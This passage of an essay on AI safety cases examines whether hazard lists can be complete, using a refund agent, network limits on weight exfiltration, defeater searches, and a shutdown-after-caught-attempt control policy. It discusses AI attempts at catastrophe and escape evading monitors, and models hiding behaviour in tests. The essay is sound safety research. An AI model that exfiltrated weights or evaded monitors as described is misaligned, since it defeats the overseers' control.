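An analyst could have noticed this gap without the reports by using a logical split. When a pump harms a patient, the patient's blood sugar is too low, too high or within the safe range. For patients in the safe range, the log listed only infection. After writing down the split, the analyst would have had to ask what else could harm these patients.

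### The claim written out

The refund agent has three commands, and an ordinary program checks every refund it approves before the bank pays. Suppose the shop wants to prevent two losses: paying a refund it doesn't owe, and leaving a refund unpaid 30 days after it falls due. Two hazards are enough:

- An approved refund that the shop doesn't owe is waiting for payment.
- A refund is still unpaid seven days after it falls due.

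In the model, the bank pays only refunds that have waited in the checking program, so the first hazard always occurs before a wrong payment. A refund must be seven days late before it can be 30 days late. The list is therefore complete, whatever the agent does.

The table sets out the whole claim, alongside an attempt to make the same kind of claim for a general-purpose agent that can type any command into an internet-connected computer. The parts that nobody can fill in are in bold.

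| Entry | Refund agent | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Losses covered | Paying a refund the shop doesn't owe; leaving one unpaid for 30 days | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| Model version | Version 4 of the refund system, with one route to the bank and an agent that may give any of its three commands at any time | The developer can name the model and its tools, but **not everything the agent can reach or change online** |
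| Level of detail | Commands, payments and waiting times, without the agent's reasons | Commands grouped by effect, but **without a reliable way to tell which group a command belongs to** |
| Method of closure | Every payment comes after a wait in the checking program; no delay reaches 30 days without passing seven | **None**, apart from adding a residual category |
| Known omissions | Mistakes by the bank; what a pattern of refusals reveals about customers | Slow harms; effects of many agents acting together; untested abilities |
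| Events that void the claim | A new command, a second route to the bank, a change to the checking program, a new loss | A new model or tool, and **discoveries by users that the developer never hears about** |

Retraining the refund agent doesn't invalidate the completeness claim about it, but letting it write its own emails to customers does. To find the unsafe commands behind each hazard, an analyst can go one level down and work through the 384 cells.

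The developer of a general-purpose agent could fill in the method of closure by listing the hazard "the agent is about to cause a catastrophe". This hazard would make the list complete but, like "unsafe state" for an aircraft, would give a designer nothing to measure.

A claim about one boundary is more useful. Clymer and colleagues give the example of weights leaving the servers. The weights can leave either over a network connection or by some other route, such as an employee carrying out a disk. If the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the network hardware lets out at most 2 gigabytes a day, copying them over the network takes at least 500 days, or 250 if the agent compresses them to half the size. On this route, the hazard "more than 100 gigabytes have left without explanation" must come before the loss, whatever commands the agent runs. The developer can make this claim without understanding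 the agent, but the agent could still do a great deal of harm without moving its weights.

### Is the claim worth making?

Ladkin and Rae's disagreement about hazard analysis carries over to AI. Ladkin's approach is to prove completeness by some criterion and then ask what the criterion leaves out. This replaces "have we thought of everything?" with smaller questions, such as whether the bank accepts instructions from anyone else.

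Other work supports him. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that an explicit, structured argument helps developers and outsiders spot shortcomings in a risk assessment. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends adding "completeness claims" wherever a step in the argument assumes the analysts have identified all the relevant cases.

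They show how such hidden assumptions matter in a sketch of a safety case about cyberattacks. A company claims that it can detect a new type of AI-assisted attack and take its model offline within seven days. It supports this claim with time limits for detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting down the model. The steps fit within seven days only if each starts as soon as the previous one ends. Once the company has written this assumption down, a reviewer can question it, for example by asking who would be on duty at the weekend.

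Rae's worry, applied here, is that writing down an assumption doesn't make it true. A proof of completeness doesn't reduce the probability that the system does something M doesn't allow. For a general-purpose agent, most of the danger may come from such behavior, in which case the proof would add almost nothing to the safety case.

A relative completeness claim might even do harm if people find the word "complete" reassuring. Feakins and colleagues report a related criticism by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case consists of evidence about risks, gathered throughout development. That describes a good safety case, but Greenblatt is worried about what people will do in practice. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries have adopted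 safety cases because the approach seems sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

Testing can't fully replace a completeness claim. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Safety cases explained* would trust a record of test flights more than an argument that "we've thought of everything", but would ideally want both. But an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing on each flight has a 37% chance of completing 100 test flights safely. The test flights also have to resemble the real one. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that testing is only one step.

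Habli and colleagues' view of context suggests a third position, that the claim is useful only for bounded deployments. They treat safety as a property of a system in a particular setting, so a general-purpose model with no specified use fits poorly with established safety practice. Developers should still make sure that such a model doesn't hide its behaviour during tests or undermine oversight, but they should assess its safety once someone has chosen a use for it. If that use has a narrow interface, choosing it also fills some of the blanks in the table.

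This third position seems closest to the truth. Rae's objection is weak against a model with three commands and one route to the bank, because two employees could check it in an afternoon, but strong against a model of everything an agent might do online. The objection is also weak against the network limit on the weights, since engineers can check the hardware even when they can't predict the agent.

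### Looking for what the claim has missed

A safety case still needs a way to find false assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) requires a systematic search for "defeaters", which are specific reasons to doubt part of the argument. People writing a safety case first build it mostly from deductive steps, then try to answer the defeaters, and finally decide whether they can accept the remaining doubts.

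Suppose the shop's evidence that every payment goes through the checking program is a month of payment records. A defeater can attack this in three ways:

- **Rebutting the claim:** somebody finds a payment that the returns desk made through an old terminal.
- **Undermining the evidence:** three days of records are missing.
- **Undercutting the step from evidence to claim:** the records are from March, but staff use the old terminal only during the Christmas rush.

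If the shop can neither refute nor confirm a defeater, the claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case. This strict rule prevents a team from letting a lot of good evidence outweigh one unanswered objection.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that gives the number of resolved defeaters, or objections, alongside the total number. The score covers only objections that somebody has raised. A team that raises three objections and answers them all scores 3 out of 3, which looks better than 38 out of 40, but the team that raised 40 has probably learned far more about its system.

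Barrett, Fox and colleagues also tried to assign probabilities to an argument. For a fragment with seven parts, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. The completeness premise is one such part. If a team is only 80% sure of it, evidence about the listed hazards cannot raise confidence in the whole argument above 80%.

To estimate such figures, Barrett, Fox and colleagues had 50 instances of a language model play experts and judge eight defeaters, or objections, to a published cybersecurity case. The instances gave seven of the defeaters a 62% to 73% chance of holding up, including the objection that developers have little incentive to shut down their own models. Barrett, Fox and colleagues value the method because others can reproduce it. But copies of one model probably share many blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence.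 The copies were also judging objections that people had already written down.

A second team can find objections that the first team never raised. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite an external review that found a missile defence system at risk of launching a missile inadvertently. Someone involved attributed the finding partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

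Two separate searches can also give a rough estimate of how many causes both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 causes of a hazard, another finds 16, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it found 60% of all causes, there are 16 / 0.6 ≈ 27 in total. Together the teams found 24 different causes, so about three are missing. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way.

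The calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that all causes are equally easy to find. If both teams find the obvious causes and miss the obscure ones, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. At Moerdijk, two teams that both believed ethylbenzene was harmless around the catalyst could have produced identical lists, which would have suggested that nothing was missing.

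Leveson has proposed assumption-based leading indicators as a way to keep checking a hazard analysis after it is finished. She observes that most accidents follow a change in the assumptions behind a system's safety. Analysts therefore record these assumptions during the analysis, and operators watch for signs that one no longer holds. She contrasts this with the chemical industry's practice of counting leaks, which would not have revealed the growing risk before the major accidents of recent decades.

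The shop could compare the bank's payments with the checking program's records every night. A payment that appears only in the bank's records would reveal a second route. An automatic test for an internet connection before each of Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises would have served the same purpose, even though the assumption there was false from the start.

Indicators of this kind can't cover an assumption that nobody recorded. Barrett, Fox and colleagues describe a similar problem with monitoring for new types of AI-assisted attack. A developer may rely on monitoring because nobody can predict these attacks, but that also means nobody can be sure the monitoring will recognise them. They suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, so that the surrounding systems can withstand unforeseen attacks.

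### Can the claim expire in time?

A system model can become wrong without any visible change. Suppose a general-purpose agent can find a kind of software flaw that nobody tested it for. A user discovers this 40 days after release and starts using it to attack companies, and the developer learns of it on day 60. The hazard list may still be complete relative to the system model, but that model has been wrong since release.

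A defender of completeness claims can reply that such claims should expire. Clymer and colleagues limit each safety case to a stated period of use and require a new assessment to extend that period. They also want auditors to revoke approval if new evidence invalidates the case. Hawkins writes that operators may have to restrict or stop a system while they assess a change.

Expiry on every model update or new tool works well for changes the developer makes, because the developer knows when they happen. It doesn't help with the hidden ability, since nothing in the system changed between release and day 60. The reply therefore also needs a limit on how much damage can occur before anyone notices.

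The refund agent has such a limit, a cap of $5,000 a day, so a week of unnoticed mistakes costs the shop at most $35,000, as long as the checking program works.

In their sketch, Barrett, Fox and colleagues try to set a limit on the damage from cyberattacks. They combine the seven-day shutdown with a claim that a new type of AI-assisted attack would do less than $1 billion of damage in seven days. Their evidence, which they made up for the example, is that no earlier new type of attack did more damage than this in the week after its detection. But damage before detection also matters, and they note that attackers sometimes exploit a flaw for a long time without anyone noticing. Earlier attacks are also a poor guide to what a more capable AI could do.

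Clymer and colleagues consider a stricter policy for cases where the AI itself attempts something catastrophic: the developer takes all its systems offline after the first serious attempt it catches. Let c be the probability that the developer catches an attempt and s the probability that the attempt succeeds. If every attempt has the same chances and the AI keeps trying, then:

P(an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one) = s / (s + c)

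With c = 0.9 and s = 0.01, this is about 1%. If an unforeseen ability let the AI try something the monitors weren't built to recognise, c might fall to 0.1 and s rise to 0.3, which gives 75%. Clymer and colleagues add that an AI may learn from attempts that nobody catches, which would make later ones more likely to succeed. The policy works well against the kinds of attempt the developer expected, but the objection is about kinds the developer didn't expect.

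An analysis that expires often also takes a lot of work to keep current. If a developer updates its model every month and a full analysis takes six weeks, each analysis is out of date before the team finishes it. The team will be tempted to put a new date on the old analysis, which is the kind of rubber-stamping Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety". The shop has to repeat its analysis only when the agent's commands, the route to the bank, the checking program or the losses change, so it has time to do the work properly each time.
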